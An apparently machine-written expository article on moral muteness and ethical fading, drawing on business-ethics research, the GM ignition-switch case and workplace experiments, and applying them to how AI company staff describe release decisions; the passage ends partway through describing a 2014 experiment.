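# Moral Muteness and Ethical Fading under Mission and Product Language

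## What moral muteness and ethical fading mean

Moral muteness and ethical fading are terms from business ethics for how moral concerns go unspoken or unnoticed at work. Moral muteness is the habit of having a moral concern but not voicing it, or voicing it only in practical or commercial terms. Bird and Waters (1989) named it in *The Moral Muteness of Managers* after interviewing managers about the moral questions in their jobs. Ethical fading is the process by which a person making a decision stops noticing its moral side. Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004) named it in *Ethical Fading* while trying to explain why people who think of themselves as honest so often act dishonestly.

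Researchers first developed the ideas of moral muteness and ethical fading by studying managers, advertising staff and negotiators. The ideas are relevant to AI companies because people there decide whether to release systems that could injure somebody, and they have two ready vocabularies for discussing that decision. Mission language is an organisation's talk of its purpose and the good it will do for the world. Product language is talk of launches, users, quality, metrics and customer needs. A team can discuss a release truthfully for an hour in either vocabulary without anyone saying that the company may harm particular people. How often this happens and whether it matters are questions of fact, and answering them requires definitions precise enough to check against evidence.

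### Holding a concern and not saying it

Molthan-Hill's *The moral muteness of managers: An Anglo-American phenomenon?* quotes Bird and Waters on managers who avoid moral terms "even when they are acting for moral reasons". These managers talk as if only the firm's interests, practicality and economic good sense guided them, but in practice they follow standards set by law, their profession or custom. The definition concerns only how managers speak, so a morally mute manager may be behaving well.

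*Moral Muteness* (Bird, 2025) describes four forms of the behavior. People keep quiet about wrongdoing they have seen, such as padded expense accounts or bribes paid by a hired agent. They also keep quiet about their ideals, or give way too soon when bargaining over something they believe in. They soften their appraisals of colleagues; one manager admitted that every employee at the firm was rated satisfactory or better, and that the ratings were untrue. Finally, they present moral concerns as matters of finance, strategy or office politics. This last form matters most for product language, because people can speak up about a moral concern without calling it one. For example, the employee who talks most about "reputational risk" may be the one most troubled about the customers.

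Muteness also comes in degrees, since people may raise a concern without pressing it. Bird retells the case of a company that made brakes for US Air Force planes. Several engineers quietly warned their superiors that the new brake was too weak to be safe. The superiors went ahead with test flights, partly to keep to the schedule, and the planes failed to stop within the expected distance. The engineers still saw the danger, but they altered the test report to allow a longer stopping distance, left their signatures off it and took the matter no further. The Air Force found the fault as soon as it tried the brakes, and the company had to redesign them at much greater expense.

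Bird and Waters report that many managers avoid moral talk because they see it as a threat to harmony, to their effectiveness and to their image as powerful people. Bird adds that people also fail to imagine other ways of speaking up. Those who learn that their firm is probably paying bribes, for example, tend to think they must either denounce it publicly and risk their jobs or say nothing. They overlook options such as asking a question, proposing another way to win the contract or finding an ally. Bird thinks anonymous hotlines are of limited help because they invite accusations, and most people with a half-formed worry do not want to accuse anybody.

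### Losing sight of it

Ethical fading happens earlier, before anyone decides what to say. Tenbrunsel and Messick describe the moral colours of a decision fading into "bleached hues that are void of moral implications". In their account, something in the surroundings, such as an incentive, prompts a person to deceive themselves a little about what is at stake. This makes them less likely to adopt an ethical decision frame and more likely to see the choice as a business, legal or personal one. If they see it as a business choice, they weigh business considerations and don't consult their moral principles. In an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, adding a system that monitored whether participants cooperated led most of them to call the situation a business decision, whereas most of those without monitoring called it an ethical one.

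Fading can happen within a single negotiation. *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 2019) divides a negotiation into the time before, during and after. Beforehand, people think about the sort of person they want to be and predict that they will act honestly. During the negotiation, they ask what makes sense for them right now, and their immediate goals hide the moral aspects. Afterwards, they remember their conduct as closer to their values than it perhaps was. *Ethical Blindness* (Palazzo, Krings and Hoffrage, 2011) uses its title phrase for the end state, a temporary inability to see the ethical dimension of a decision. Even then, the person still holds their values, and may be shocked when the situation changes and they look back.

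Ethical fading occurs only when a person fails to notice, at the time, an ethical issue that they would recognise by their own standards. This makes it different from disagreement. An employee who has weighed a risk to the public and judged it worth taking has not undergone fading, even if the judgement is wrong. Neither has someone who never thought such a risk mattered.

The two ideas therefore differ in whether a person fails to see the moral issue or sees it but doesn't talk about it. Minette Drumwright and Patrick Murphy made much the same distinction after interviewing people in advertising agencies. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Study finds moral myopia and muteness in marketing*, they used "moral myopia" for failing to see an issue and "moral muteness" for being unwilling to talk about a recognised one. They also found people who saw moral issues and talked about them,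 and credited them with "moral imagination".

| | Says it in moral terms | Does not say it in moral terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Sees the moral issue** | Open moral speech: "people could get hurt, and it would be our doing" | Moral muteness: silence, or the concern recast as cost, quality or reputation |
| **Does not see the moral issue** | Moral words with no grip on the decision at hand, such as a company value recited by rote | Ethical fading, if the person's own standards would normally have picked the issue out |

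The two cells on the right look identical from outside. Two colleagues can sign the same memo about "quality", one keeping a worry private and the other having none. Telling them apart takes evidence of what each privately thought.

Moral muteness differs from lying, which means asserting what one believes to be false. A morally mute person can spend a whole career making only true statements about cost and schedule. Bird counts muteness as a kind of deception because it conceals the person's convictions, but the brake engineers went further when they altered the report. Silence is a wider category than muteness. People also say nothing because they have no view, because a colleague has already made the point, or because nobody asked them, and in these cases they are not holding back a conviction.

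"Ethics washing", or moral talk for show, is close to the opposite of muteness. Bird contrasts the mute person with the hypocrite, who claims convictions they do not hold. A firm can have both problems if it uses moral language in its public statements but never in its meetings. Bird suspects that when people mostly hear moral talk used for self-praise or blame, they come to associate it with saints, sinners and shutting down debate, and so keep their real concerns to themselves.

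### Four aids to self-deception

Tenbrunsel and Messick trace ethical fading to self-deception, in which a person acts in their own interest while falsely believing that they upheld their principles. They name four things that make self-deception easier.

The first, euphemism, bears most directly on company language. A euphemism replaces a plain expression with a milder one that hides some of the harm, the victim or the person responsible. Accounting that may be illegal is called "aggressive", and layoffs are called "right sizing". Tenbrunsel and Messick recall that the tobacco industry, faced with growing evidence that its product was addictive, fought over the definition of addiction. They do not condemn euphemism as such, since people need metaphors to simplify a complicated world. A metaphor becomes a problem when it hides the moral implications, and a worse one when people treat the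 label as an explanation, so that "We are right sizing" sounds like a reason for the layoffs.

The slippery slope has two parts. The first is numbing, in which people reproach themselves less each time they repeat a doubtful act. The second is a kind of faulty induction, in which a person approves today's step because it differs so little from yesterday's, which they have already accepted. Palazzo and colleagues compare this to judging weights by hand. Most people can tell 30 grams from 40 but not 930 from 940, because the difference a person can notice depends on the starting weight. If people always start from yesterday's decision, no single step feels like a departure, and nobody compares today's practice with the one from years ago.

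People also misjudge causes. They look for a person to blame and ignore the system around that person, so the system doesn't change. They see other people's conduct as easier to change than their own, so they shift the blame to others. They also judge a harm they allowed less severely than one they caused. Someone who withholds a warning, for example, can feel that whoever failed to ask is responsible for the harm. In each case, the person concludes that the problem is somebody else's and so doesn't recognize that they face a moral choice.

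The last aid is having a point of view. A person who tries to imagine how a decision will affect others still does so from their own position. Tenbrunsel and Messick treat the belief that one has an objective view as a form of self-deception, because it hides how poorly people can judge the effects of their behaviour on others. That is a broad use of the word, since an honest mistake about someone else's experience seems to become self-deception only if the person had some motive for leaving it uncorrected.

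Only one of the four aids is about words. A company could write in plain English and still drift into unethical conduct by small steps, or blame its users for harms that its own design makes more likely. And a page full of euphemisms does not prove that its writers had lost sight of the ethical issues.

### Bandura on euphemistic labelling

The psychologist Albert Bandura had already included euphemism in a larger theory. Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, starts from the idea that people mostly keep to their moral standards because breaking them would bring self-condemnation. The standards work only when something activates them. Bandura uses "moral disengagement" for the ways a person can leave them inactive: redescribing the act (which includes euphemistic labelling), playing down their own part in it, ignoring or distorting its effects, or dehumanising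 or blaming the victims.

Bandura distinguishes three kinds of euphemistic language. Sanitising words make an act sound harmless, as when air crews speak of "servicing the target" or the nuclear industry calls an explosion an "energetic disassembly". The agentless passive removes the person who acted, so that events seem to happen by themselves. Bandura's comic example is a driver who told the police that a telephone pole was approaching and had struck the car. The third kind is jargon borrowed from a respectable activity. Members of the Nixon administration called a criminal conspiracy a "game plan" and the conspirators "team players". An American arms dealer named Terpil, who sold weapons and assassination equipment to despots through a firm called Intercontinental Technology, spoke of meeting "consumer needs". This phrase was useful to Terpil because it is ordinary product language that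 most people use innocently.

Mission language fits a different part of the theory, which Bandura calls moral justification, in which people present harmful conduct as serving a worthy purpose. He considers it especially powerful because it gives people self-approval as well as removing guilt. If mission language narrows what people notice, it probably does so by drawing their attention to one large moral good and away from smaller or nearer ones. Palazzo and colleagues allow for this when they argue that any frame, including an ethical one, can blind people who apply it too rigidly. Because mission language used this way contains plenty of moral words, counting such words in a company's documents would miss the problem.

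### How muteness could turn into fading

Moral muteness occurs when individuals hold back their moral concerns. Bird and Waters thought that a group of people who do this could end up with members who have no such concerns to hold back. They list "moral amnesia" about the ethical dimensions of business among the harmful long-term effects of muteness.

Suppose an engineer thinks that a new feature takes advantage of lonely people. Saying so feels naive, so the engineer instead tells the meeting that the feature could hurt long-term retention, the share of users who stay. Palazzo and colleagues describe the pressure behind this first translation when they write that managers feel obliged to restate private ethical concerns in public economic language.

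Colleagues then answer the concern they heard. They run a test and find that lonely users stay longer. The objection has failed as the engineer phrased it, though the result is exactly what the engineer feared. The minutes record "retention risk: tested, resolved" but not the moral concern, because nobody stated it.

A year later, a newcomer reads the minutes and learns that features of this kind raise a question about retention, and that the company knows how to settle it. The newcomer is not suppressing a moral concern. Palazzo and colleagues make a similar point with a finding from marine biology. Researchers asked three generations of fishermen in the Gulf of California how the fish stock had changed. Each generation took as natural the stock it had found when it began to fish, so the oldest saw a dramatic decline and the youngest saw little. The same shift could happen sooner in an office,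 where people join and leave much faster than generations of fishermen do.

After giving the commercial reason often enough, the engineer may also come to believe that it was the real one. Palazzo and colleagues think that knowing rationalisations sometimes become beliefs in this way.

Each step is plausible, but the sequence as a whole is still a hypothesis, and it can break at several points. The engineer may stay and explain the original concern to the newcomer. The minutes may record the reason along with the metric. A regulator or a journalist may ask the question in plain words. Translating the concern into product language can also succeed. If the test had shown that lonely users left, the company would have dropped the feature, and the engineer would have protected them without mentioning ethics. Muteness and fading also influence each other. In the Notre Dame account, failing to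 see an ethical issue helps explain failing to speak about it, and the teaching notes in Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Muteness* describe the two as often reinforcing each other. Good evidence for the sequence would come from tracking one concern through several years of documents and asking people at each stage what they thought it was about.

### Telling a euphemism from a technical term

Specialists need technical terms, and not all of them are evasions. A workable test is to compare the term with the plain sentence it replaces and check whether the reader can still tell what the harm is, who suffers it, and who causes it. If the term removes any of these and the surrounding text doesn't restore it, the term functions as a euphemism, whatever its user intended.

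"Right sizing" leaves out the people who lose their jobs. "Externality", which Tenbrunsel and Messick list as a euphemism, is harder to judge. To an economist, it means a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, and the word obscures nothing if the economist goes on to name the factory, the river and the villagers downstream. But if a strategy paper says only that the plan "may involve some externalities", the reader cannot tell what the damage is or whom it affects.

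So the test applies to a word as a particular audience reads it in a particular passage. A safety engineer who reads "false negative rate of 2 percent" on a filter for dangerous requests knows that 2 in every 100 dangerous requests get through. Board members may see only a respectable number, but one added sentence could explain what it means. The test can show that information is missing, but not whether its absence changed anyone's judgement.

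### One decision in four vocabularies

In an invented example, a company has built an assistant that answers questions about health and plans to release it on Monday. In 4 of 2,000 test conversations, the assistant told a person posing as a heart patient to stop taking a medicine the patient needed. The developers believe they could fix most of the fault in three weeks. The leadership keeps the Monday release. Four employees write up the decision.

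| Terms | What the employee writes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | "If we release on Monday, some people who trust us may stop a medicine they need, and some of them could die. We can prevent most of that by waiting three weeks, and we are choosing not to." | How many people the assistant would help in those three weeks; how often the error occurs |
| Product | "Medication answers miss the quality bar in 0.2% of sessions. Ship with a known issue; fix in the next update." | What a miss does to a patient; that the next update cannot undo it; who chose to accept it |
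| Legal | "Some exposure on medication queries. The terms of use say that this is not medical advice. Acceptable." | The patient, whose place as the party at risk the company has taken; whether anyone reads the terms |
| Mission | "Every week of delay keeps free health guidance from millions of people who have no doctor." | The people harmed by the early release; that most of the benefit would still arrive three weeks later |

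Every statement in the table could be true. Only the product version gives the error rate, which any sensible person would want before deciding, and the mission version includes a real moral consideration that the moral version lacks. The moral version is therefore incomplete, and the other three shouldn't be treated as disguises. But only the moral version identifies the harm, who would suffer it and who would cause it in a single statement.

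The same wording in the product version could come from either muteness or fading. The writer may have worried about the heart patients but chosen "quality bar" as the phrase most likely to win a delay, which would be muteness. Or the writer may have thought only about a quality bar, which would be fading if this person would normally care about patients.

### Is it self-deception, or just an excuse?

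The account depends on distinguishing three cases that are hard to tell apart. A manager who approved a harmful plan may not have seen the harm, may have seen it and persuaded themselves the plan was acceptable, or may have known all along and made up an innocent explanation later. The manager can say "it never occurred to me" in all three cases, so what looks like a psychological process may be an excuse.

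Philosophers have a related worry that self-deception, taken literally, requires one person to know something and not know it at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) reports that virtually everything about the notion is in dispute, including whether people do it intentionally. In *Always the hero to ourselves*, a review of the psychology, Moore (2016) concedes that most studies do not show two contradictory beliefs in one mind at once. In the classic attempt to show this, Gur and Sackheim (1979) played participants thirty clips of their own and other people's voices. Participants' skin reacted to their own voice whether or not they consciously recognised it. The result is clever, but recognising a voice is very different from making a decision about a product.

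Evidence on dishonest conduct often doesn't show whether people failed to see the ethical issue or saw it and went ahead anyway. In a 1998 experiment by Tenbrunsel, negotiators misrepresented their information more often when they stood to win $100 than when they stood to win $1. The usual interpretation was that they had calculated. Rees and colleagues propose that the larger prize may have drawn attention to the self and let the ethical side fade, but the result is consistent with both explanations. They also quote a trader who recalled everyone wondering how the fraudster Bernard Madoff produced such impossibly steady returns: "You'd stop yourself from wondering." They offer this as an example of fading, but it reads at least as naturally as a description of someone who noticed and chose not to look.

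Defenders of the idea can reply that fading avoids the paradox of self-deception because it requires only that the moral aspect played no part at the moment of decision. Ordinary selective attention can bring that about. Moore describes how people attend to flattering evidence, redefine what they did and misremember it afterwards, none of which involves believing a contradiction. One of Moore's MBA students wrote that theft was wrong and that he would never steal, then described taking a newspaper from Starbucks every day without paying, under what he called a new "purchasing policy". When Moore pointed out the inconsistency, the student maintained his position and showed no sign of insincerity. Moore notes that Bandura also denies that moral disengagement requires literal self-deception.

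An excuse can also become a belief over time. In a 1958 study, the psychologist Judson Mills asked schoolchildren what they thought of cheating and then gave them a chance to cheat. Those who cheated became more lenient about it afterwards. Their leniency may have begun as an excuse, but once a child believes it, it can influence whether they cheat on the next test.

The reply saves the concept but does not make individual cases easier to diagnose. Notes and messages written before anyone knew the outcome can show what people were considering, and they are much better evidence than memories. Palazzo and colleagues open their case for ethical blindness with recollections, including one from Dennis Gioia, who took part in Ford's handling of the Pinto, a car with a dangerous fuel tank. Years afterwards, he asked why he had not seen how grave the problem was. But Palazzo and colleagues later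 explain that people's memories of what they once believed shift towards what they have since learned, so by their own account such recollections are weak evidence. A well-timed reminder may help a person who has lost sight of an issue but will do little for one who is pretending, so the diagnosis also matters in practice.

### Three claims to test separately

The worry about mission and product language at AI companies combines three claims that each need separate evidence.

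1. **People say less than they believe.** Testing this takes two observations of the same people, one of what they privately think and one of what they say to colleagues. Interviews with managers bear on it, as do experiments on the moral mum effect, the tendency to refuse an unethical request without calling it unethical.
2. **Wording changes judgement.** Here the best evidence comes from experiments in which the facts and the payoffs stay fixed and only the words differ.
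3. **Both happen at AI companies and affect decisions there.** This needs documents or testimony from inside those companies, along with some reason to think that a decision would have gone differently in plainer words. Managers in other industries could be mute, and students in laboratories could respond to labels, without any AI company having released a system that it would otherwise have held back.

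## What managers in other industries said and wrote

The managers interviewed for Waters and Bird's *The Moral Dimension of Organizational Culture* (1987) talked readily about morality when asked. In open-ended interviews, they described laying off people whose severance pay would soon run out, replacing a reliable 60-year-old receptionist because the job now called for typing, and deciding whether an employee with heart trouble could keep working against medical advice. In almost half the cases, the managers judged the conduct immoral, morally ambiguous or morally uncertain.

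Morality was "a live topic for individual managers" but "close to a non-topic among groups of managers". Most managers held similar standards and thought that people who openly broke them deserved censure. But because nobody discussed the standards, managers often felt alone with hard decisions, a strain Waters and Bird call moral stress. The standards were also too general to settle many decisions. A manager who believed in honesty could still be unsure when legitimate bluffing in a negotiation becomes a lie. Managers might have helped each other with such questions if they had felt able to ask.

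Some managers eased the strain by describing their actions differently. One phoned the lowest bidder in a sealed competition and offered the contract in return for another ten percent off. The manager called this standard practice and assumed the bidders expected it. Another sold products containing more toxic material than some American jurisdictions allowed, and thought those limits were unrealistic. A manager who had moved expenses into a tax category with a faster write-off called it a judgement call and added, "I don't know if that involves ethics or morals." Only the tax remark looks like ethical fading. The seller of the toxic products was plainly aware of the moral objection, having repeated it before dismissing it.

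These interviews are good evidence that some managers hold convictions they don't voice at work. They are weaker evidence of what the managers said instead, because the interviewers heard the private views directly but relied on the managers' own accounts of what they said to colleagues. (Later experimenters recorded what people said.) Waters and Bird also warn that their method encouraged people to dwell on times they had behaved well, and that they were not trying to measure how often managers misbehaved. The interviews therefore don't show how often managers judge something morally and then describe it in other terms.

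### What managers feared, and what their silence cost

Bird and Waters reported in *The Moral Muteness of Managers* that managers saw moral talk as a threat to harmony, their effectiveness and their image. The 1987 interviews help explain why they saw it that way.

The fear of disrupting harmony had some basis, since some managers had been censured or ostracised after criticising colleagues candidly. But much of the avoidance concerned more trivial matters. One manager quoted by Bird had inherited a subordinate who dressed sloppily and had poor personal hygiene, and no previous manager had been able to face bringing it up.

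The worry about effectiveness makes sense because moral decisions can be expensive. Managers told the interviewers that fair pricing lost the firm revenue, better washrooms raised its capital needs, and refusing to bluff could lose it a contract. Someone who raises a moral concern in a meeting may therefore bring the group an extra expense without a clear instruction about what to do. The threat to a manager's image is that one who calls a plan unfair, without citing a budget figure or rule, may seem to have run out of stronger arguments.

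Bird and Waters name four long-term harms of the silence: moral amnesia, moral stress, neglected abuses and weaker authority for ethical standards. The 1987 interviews support these to very different degrees. Managers described the stress at first hand. Neglect of abuses follows fairly directly from silence, since a firm is unlikely to correct a practice that nobody mentions, such as dumping toxic waste in a local river. The claim about weaker authority rests on an argument about promises. Waters and Bird think people feel bound by a norm mainly when they have agreed to it openly, in front of colleagues who will see whether they keep to it, so a written code of ethics can tell people what the standards are but does not make them feel bound.

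Moral amnesia has the least support. The managers in the interviews were aware of moral standards and had ways to think about them, the opposite of what amnesia would produce. Perhaps amnesia takes longer to develop, or affects people who join later.

Managers do sometimes use moral language at work, and Bird and Waters, working with Frances Westley, identified seven uses for it. Managers use it to clarify issues, argue over justifications, cite norms, praise and blame people, and defend or attack those in authority. They also use it to rationalise doubtful conduct and to vent frustration, two uses the researchers consider dysfunctional. A manager's use of moral language in a meeting is therefore poor evidence of moral concern.

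### Superiors who avoid knowing

Jackall's *Moral Mazes* (1988), a study of managers in large American corporations, is darker. Waters and Bird met people who had private convictions but nowhere to discuss them, whereas Jackall describes a bureaucracy that produces its own ethic. He argues that managers' habits of thought also supply the vocabulary for many public issues. Molthan-Hill's *The moral muteness of managers* summarises Jackall's managers as people who leave their own values outside the organisation and do what their superiors ask.

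In one of Jackall's examples, a superior gets a questionable thing done without ever discussing it. The superior asks a subordinate for their "best thinking" on a problem, then answers each report by saying the subordinate can do better. This goes on until the subordinate arrives at the solution the superior wanted all along, having worked out every detail, including who will get hurt. The superior now has the plan but has avoided what Jackall calls "guilty knowledge", and can truthfully deny knowing the details.

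Here the superior arranges matters so that the concern never reaches them in a definite form, which is different from muteness. It isn't quite fading either, since a person who takes such care not to learn something presumably suspects what it is. The distinction matters when reading a company's records, because vague language in a memo to an executive may come from a writer who is afraid to be plain or from an executive who has taught the writer to be vague.

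Jackall's managers may also have had fewer moral objections to keep quiet about. Many of them regarded bribes, juggled inventory values and hidden reserves of money as part of running a large corporation. A manager who has come to think this way is no longer suppressing a moral objection when they discuss a bribe as a business expense. Waters and Bird's interviewees, by contrast, still had moral objections and said so when asked. The two studies used different methods and covered different people, and both kinds of manager could work in the same company.

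### Not seeing and not saying in advertising agencies

Minette Drumwright and Patrick Murphy based their distinction between moral myopia and moral muteness on research published in 2004. They interviewed more than 50 practitioners at 29 advertising agencies in eight American cities. The sample covered every level of seniority, according to the McCombs School of Business's *Business Ethics Is Not an Oxymoron*.

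The two groups gave quite different reasons. According to the University of Notre Dame's summary, those who kept quiet said that they separated private convictions from professional decisions, that they couldn't say no to a client, that ethical advertising was bland and bad for business, or that raising one issue would only lead to others. All of these reasons presuppose that the speaker has noticed something worth raising. Those who didn't see an issue said that consumers were too smart to be fooled, that society was to blame, or that anything legal was moral. Some cited free speech. Others had grown too close to their clients or preferred not to look.

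Some of the second group may simply have disagreed with the interviewers. If a copywriter has thought about it and honestly believes that advertisements don't fool people, calling the belief "moral myopia" assumes that the copywriter is wrong. *Advertisers on "moral mute?"* (2004), a blog post written from press coverage before the study came out, makes a broader version of this complaint, accusing Drumwright and Murphy of breaking the first rule of qualitative research by supplying the moral terms themselves. The complaint has some force against myopia but much less against muteness, because a researcher who waited for mute people to raise ethics unprompted would never find any. The researcher needs a sign that the person had seen the issue, such as an admission like "I keep my convictions out of it."

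Nearly all the practitioners in the study who took ethics seriously and talked about it worked at agencies with widely held, clearly stated norms that encouraged such talk. This fits Waters and Bird's view that people speak up when their colleagues do. It could also mean that people who care about ethics look for jobs at these agencies, and interviews at a single point in time can't rule that out.

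### Later managers, and German ones

All of this research describes North American workplaces, and much of it dates from the 1980s. To test whether the pattern holds elsewhere, Molthan-Hill interviewed 14 British and 17 German managers in food retail and energy between 2002 and 2004, asking both groups the same questions about environmental issues. The British managers stressed their moral neutrality, while the German managers tended to use moral arguments and often gave them more weight than financial ones.

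The sample was small and included only one manager from most companies, but it shows that managers can run large businesses and talk about right and wrong without feeling unprofessional. This suggests that muteness depends a good deal on what people in a particular place consider a serious argument.

The old pattern persisted in Britain. Molthan-Hill describes Tony Watson's research on a manager called Glenn Ferness, who translated her values into business arguments by showing that what she thought was right would also be good for the firm. This is a clear case of muteness, because Watson had evidence of both the values and the translation. In 2000, Andrew Crane found muteness even in companies that put social goals ahead of economic ones. Their senior managers talked intensively about their moral values but were reluctant to use that language at other levels of the organisation. A company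 can evidently have a moral purpose and still discuss its daily work in terms of cost and efficiency.

Austin (2021), in *Study: Management Without Morals Can Lead to Employees' Unethical Behavior*, describes three survey-based studies of 1,034 workers. Where managers failed to respond to the ethical side of business situations, employees showed less moral courage and more unethical behaviour. Surveys like these can't show whether the managers' silence or the misconduct came first, since managers may also go quiet where misconduct is already common.

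Moral muteness persisted after the 1980s, at least in the English-speaking world, and later interviewers found something similar in technology firms. Since Waters and Bird did their research, some companies have begun to employ people whose job is to raise ethical issues. A much larger share of what employees say to each other is also now in writing, where courts and regulators can read it, so companies have a new reason to care about the words employees use.

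### Learning to talk like a nuclear strategist

The managers in these studies knew moral words but avoided them, whereas Carol Cohn studied a group whose professional vocabulary had hardly any. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987) describes the summer workshop on nuclear strategy that Cohn attended in 1984 and the year she then spent among civilian experts who planned for nuclear war. Cohn liked many of these experts, who called an attack on cities "countervalue" and the people it would kill "collateral damage".

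When Cohn asked questions in ordinary English, the experts treated her as ignorant or naive, so she learned their language. She enjoyed speaking it, and it let her follow arguments she could not have followed before. But as she became fluent, she found it harder to express the concerns she had arrived with. The vocabulary described what weapons do to other weapons and had no natural place for human suffering. It also had no word for "peace". The nearest term was "strategic stability", which refers to a balance of forces. Anyone who said "peace" sounded like an activist and was no longer taken seriously.

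Cohn's evidence is one person's account of her own mind, and she went in as a critic. But unlike the interview studies, it follows the same person from before she learned a new vocabulary until after. She reports that she held back concerns to be taken seriously, which is muteness, and that at times she stopped thinking about the people under the bombs, which is fading. The change was reversible, since she later wrote about it in plain English. Cohn also had new colleagues and wanted their respect, and either could have shifted her attention even if she had never learned terms like "countervalue".

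### General Motors' list of words to avoid

A plant manager told Waters and Bird that morality had about the same standing in business as safety had had twenty years earlier. Nobody wanted to discuss safety then, but it had since become the first item at every meeting at his company. Two decades after he said this, General Motors was training engineers to avoid writing the word "safety."

The training became public because of a faulty ignition switch. In some of GM's small cars, the key could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which stopped the engine and disabled the power steering and airbags. GM took about a decade to recall the cars. Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) links the switches to 124 deaths and 275 injuries. In May 2014 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, fined GM $35 million for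 reporting the defect late. It attached a January 2008 set of GM training slides to the settlement, NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014).

GM's trainers told engineers to write only facts, "without judgmental adjectives and speculation". Their slides listed 68 words to avoid, according to Design Engineering's *The 68 words GM engineers shouldn't use*. The list included lurid terms, such as "Hindenburg", "widow-maker" and "rolling sarcophagus", and ordinary words for discussing danger, such as "dangerous", "serious", "life-threatening", "defect" and "safety". The slides also gave replacements.

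| Avoid | Write instead | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Issue, condition, matter | No longer learns that something is wrong |
| Safety | Has potential safety implications | Learns of a possibility where the writer may have seen a danger |
| Defect | Does not perform to design | Loses the term that carries a legal duty |
| Bad | Above, below or exceeds specification | Learns what the part is being compared with |
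| Failed | Broke and separated 10mm | Learns what actually happened |

The last two replacements are improvements, because an engineer can do much more with "broke and separated 10mm" than with "failed" and doesn't need the word "Hindenburg". The trainers also had a fair point about comments from employees who drove company cars. "Scary for the customer" doesn't help anyone find a fault, but a note that the wipers ran for a few seconds and then quit for several minutes does.

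The replacement for "defect" is harder to defend. According to NHTSA, US law requires a manufacturer to notify the agency and owners when it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect is related to safety. The manufacturer then has five working days to tell the agency. The trainers discouraged both "defect" and "safety", which are therefore the two words an engineer most needs when warning a superior that the company may have to act.

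They had courts and newspapers in mind. One slide showed headlines about recalls, and another quoted a DaimlerChrysler memo that a plaintiff's lawyers had used at trial. The same slides also show how the cautious style can understate danger. They list a "near thermal event" among the technical reasons for recalls, which presumably means that something almost caught fire. For a floor mat that could trap the accelerator, the wording is that the pedal "may not return to idle" when the driver lifts their foot.

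### Did the wording delay the recall?

In *GM Consent Order Press Conference*, Friedman (2014), NHTSA's acting head, said only that the training "could have compounded" GM's problems. Friedman called the discouraged words essential for engineers who needed to report a suspicion to their superiors. The consent order requires GM to disavow the offending slides in its training, and that requirement continues after the rest of the order expires at three years. None of this establishes that an engineer withheld a warning because of the list.

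The dates suggest that the list was not a main cause. GM's engineers had already classified the switch as a non-safety matter when they opened a file on it in November 2004, more than three years before the training session. The session was for interior trim engineers, though GM's product investigators also had the writing guidelines on their website.

There is better evidence about GM's use of the word "stall". *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) records that in February 2005 GM sent its dealers a notice about the switch that mentioned a possible "stall". Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, led the inquiry for GM, which drew on more than 350 interviews and 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. In December 2005 GM sent out a fuller bulletin, which also went to NHTSA. Product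 investigators had removed "stall" from an early draft. In CNN's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014), the manager who drafted the bulletin explains that "stall" was a "hot" word because it might suggest a safety problem, and so a recall. Others at GM confirmed that they worried about drawing NHTSA's attention.

So GM staff chose this wording deliberately, to influence readers outside the company, but they may not have been hiding what they believed. Valukas found that people at GM generally did not see a stall in a moving car as a safety problem, because they thought a driver could still steer to the side of the road. The engineers also didn't know that the airbags would fail when the key slipped. If that is right, the investigators were avoiding a word that they expected the regulator to misread. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, objected that Valukas had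 left out evidence that GM did treat stalling as a safety defect. If the group is right, the deletion looks much more like concealment. In a 2015 agreement, GM admitted that it had failed to disclose a safety defect to NHTSA and had misled consumers about it (U.S. Department of Justice, *Manhattan US Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*).

How GM's engineers classified the faulty switch mattered more than the words they used for it. Employees had heard two rules from above, which CNN quotes as "when safety is at issue, cost is irrelevant" and "cost is everything". The engineers had classified the switch as a customer satisfaction problem, so the second rule applied and they could reject a repair for lack of a business case. In MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), Valukas concludes that the failure to treat the fault as a safety issue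 "directly impacted the level of urgency". This is a documented case of a decision frame affecting what a company did, but the engineers adopted that frame because they misunderstood how the car worked, and there's no sign that a euphemism had misled them.

GM was slow to recall its cars even after an engineer described the defect plainly. In September 2012 the engineer wrote in an email, quoted by Friedman, that a driver's knee could turn off the ignition and that the airbags would then not deploy. Senior executives received detailed briefings around the same time. GM did not decide to report the defect until 31 January 2014.

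If wording made a difference anywhere, it was most likely in a 2009 presentation that informed one of GM's chief executives about the stalling. The relevant part dealt only with reducing warranty costs and, CNN reports, did not mention airbags, accidents or deaths. An executive who read it would have had no reason to treat the switch as urgent. The published findings don't establish whether the presenters knew enough to have written anything else, or whether the executive would have ordered a recall if they had.

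## Experiments on how people voice moral concerns at work

Interviewers rely on managers' accounts of what they said to colleagues, but experimenters can record people's responses directly. They give working adults a short scenario in which someone at work makes an improper request, ask them to write what they would say in reply, and then ask whether the request was unethical. Comparing the two answers shows how many people thought the request was wrong but didn't say so.

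In 2011, Ryan Bisel, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, and three colleagues published an experiment in which 195 working adults replied to an unethical request from an imagined supervisor, coworker or subordinate. Most did not call the request unethical, whoever made it. The researchers named this tendency the moral mum effect, after the "mum effect", an older term for people's reluctance to pass on bad news.

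The 2011 experiment did not establish what people say instead of a moral objection. In *Denying What Workers Believe Are Unethical Workplace Requests*, Bisel and Kramer (2014) repeated the experiment with new participants and looked more closely at the reasons those participants gave.

### Refusing to pay for lunch

The 234 participants were 41 years old on average and had worked for more than 18 years. Bisel and Kramer randomly assigned each of them to answer a boss, a coworker or a subordinate. In the boss's version, the participant is an office manager whose boss wants a company cheque to cover his personal lunch. The participant believes the expense clearly violates company policy, and paying it would leave no discretionary money for the rest of the month.

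After participants wrote their replies, the researchers asked them whether they believed the request was unethical and excluded the 37 who said no, leaving 234 participants.

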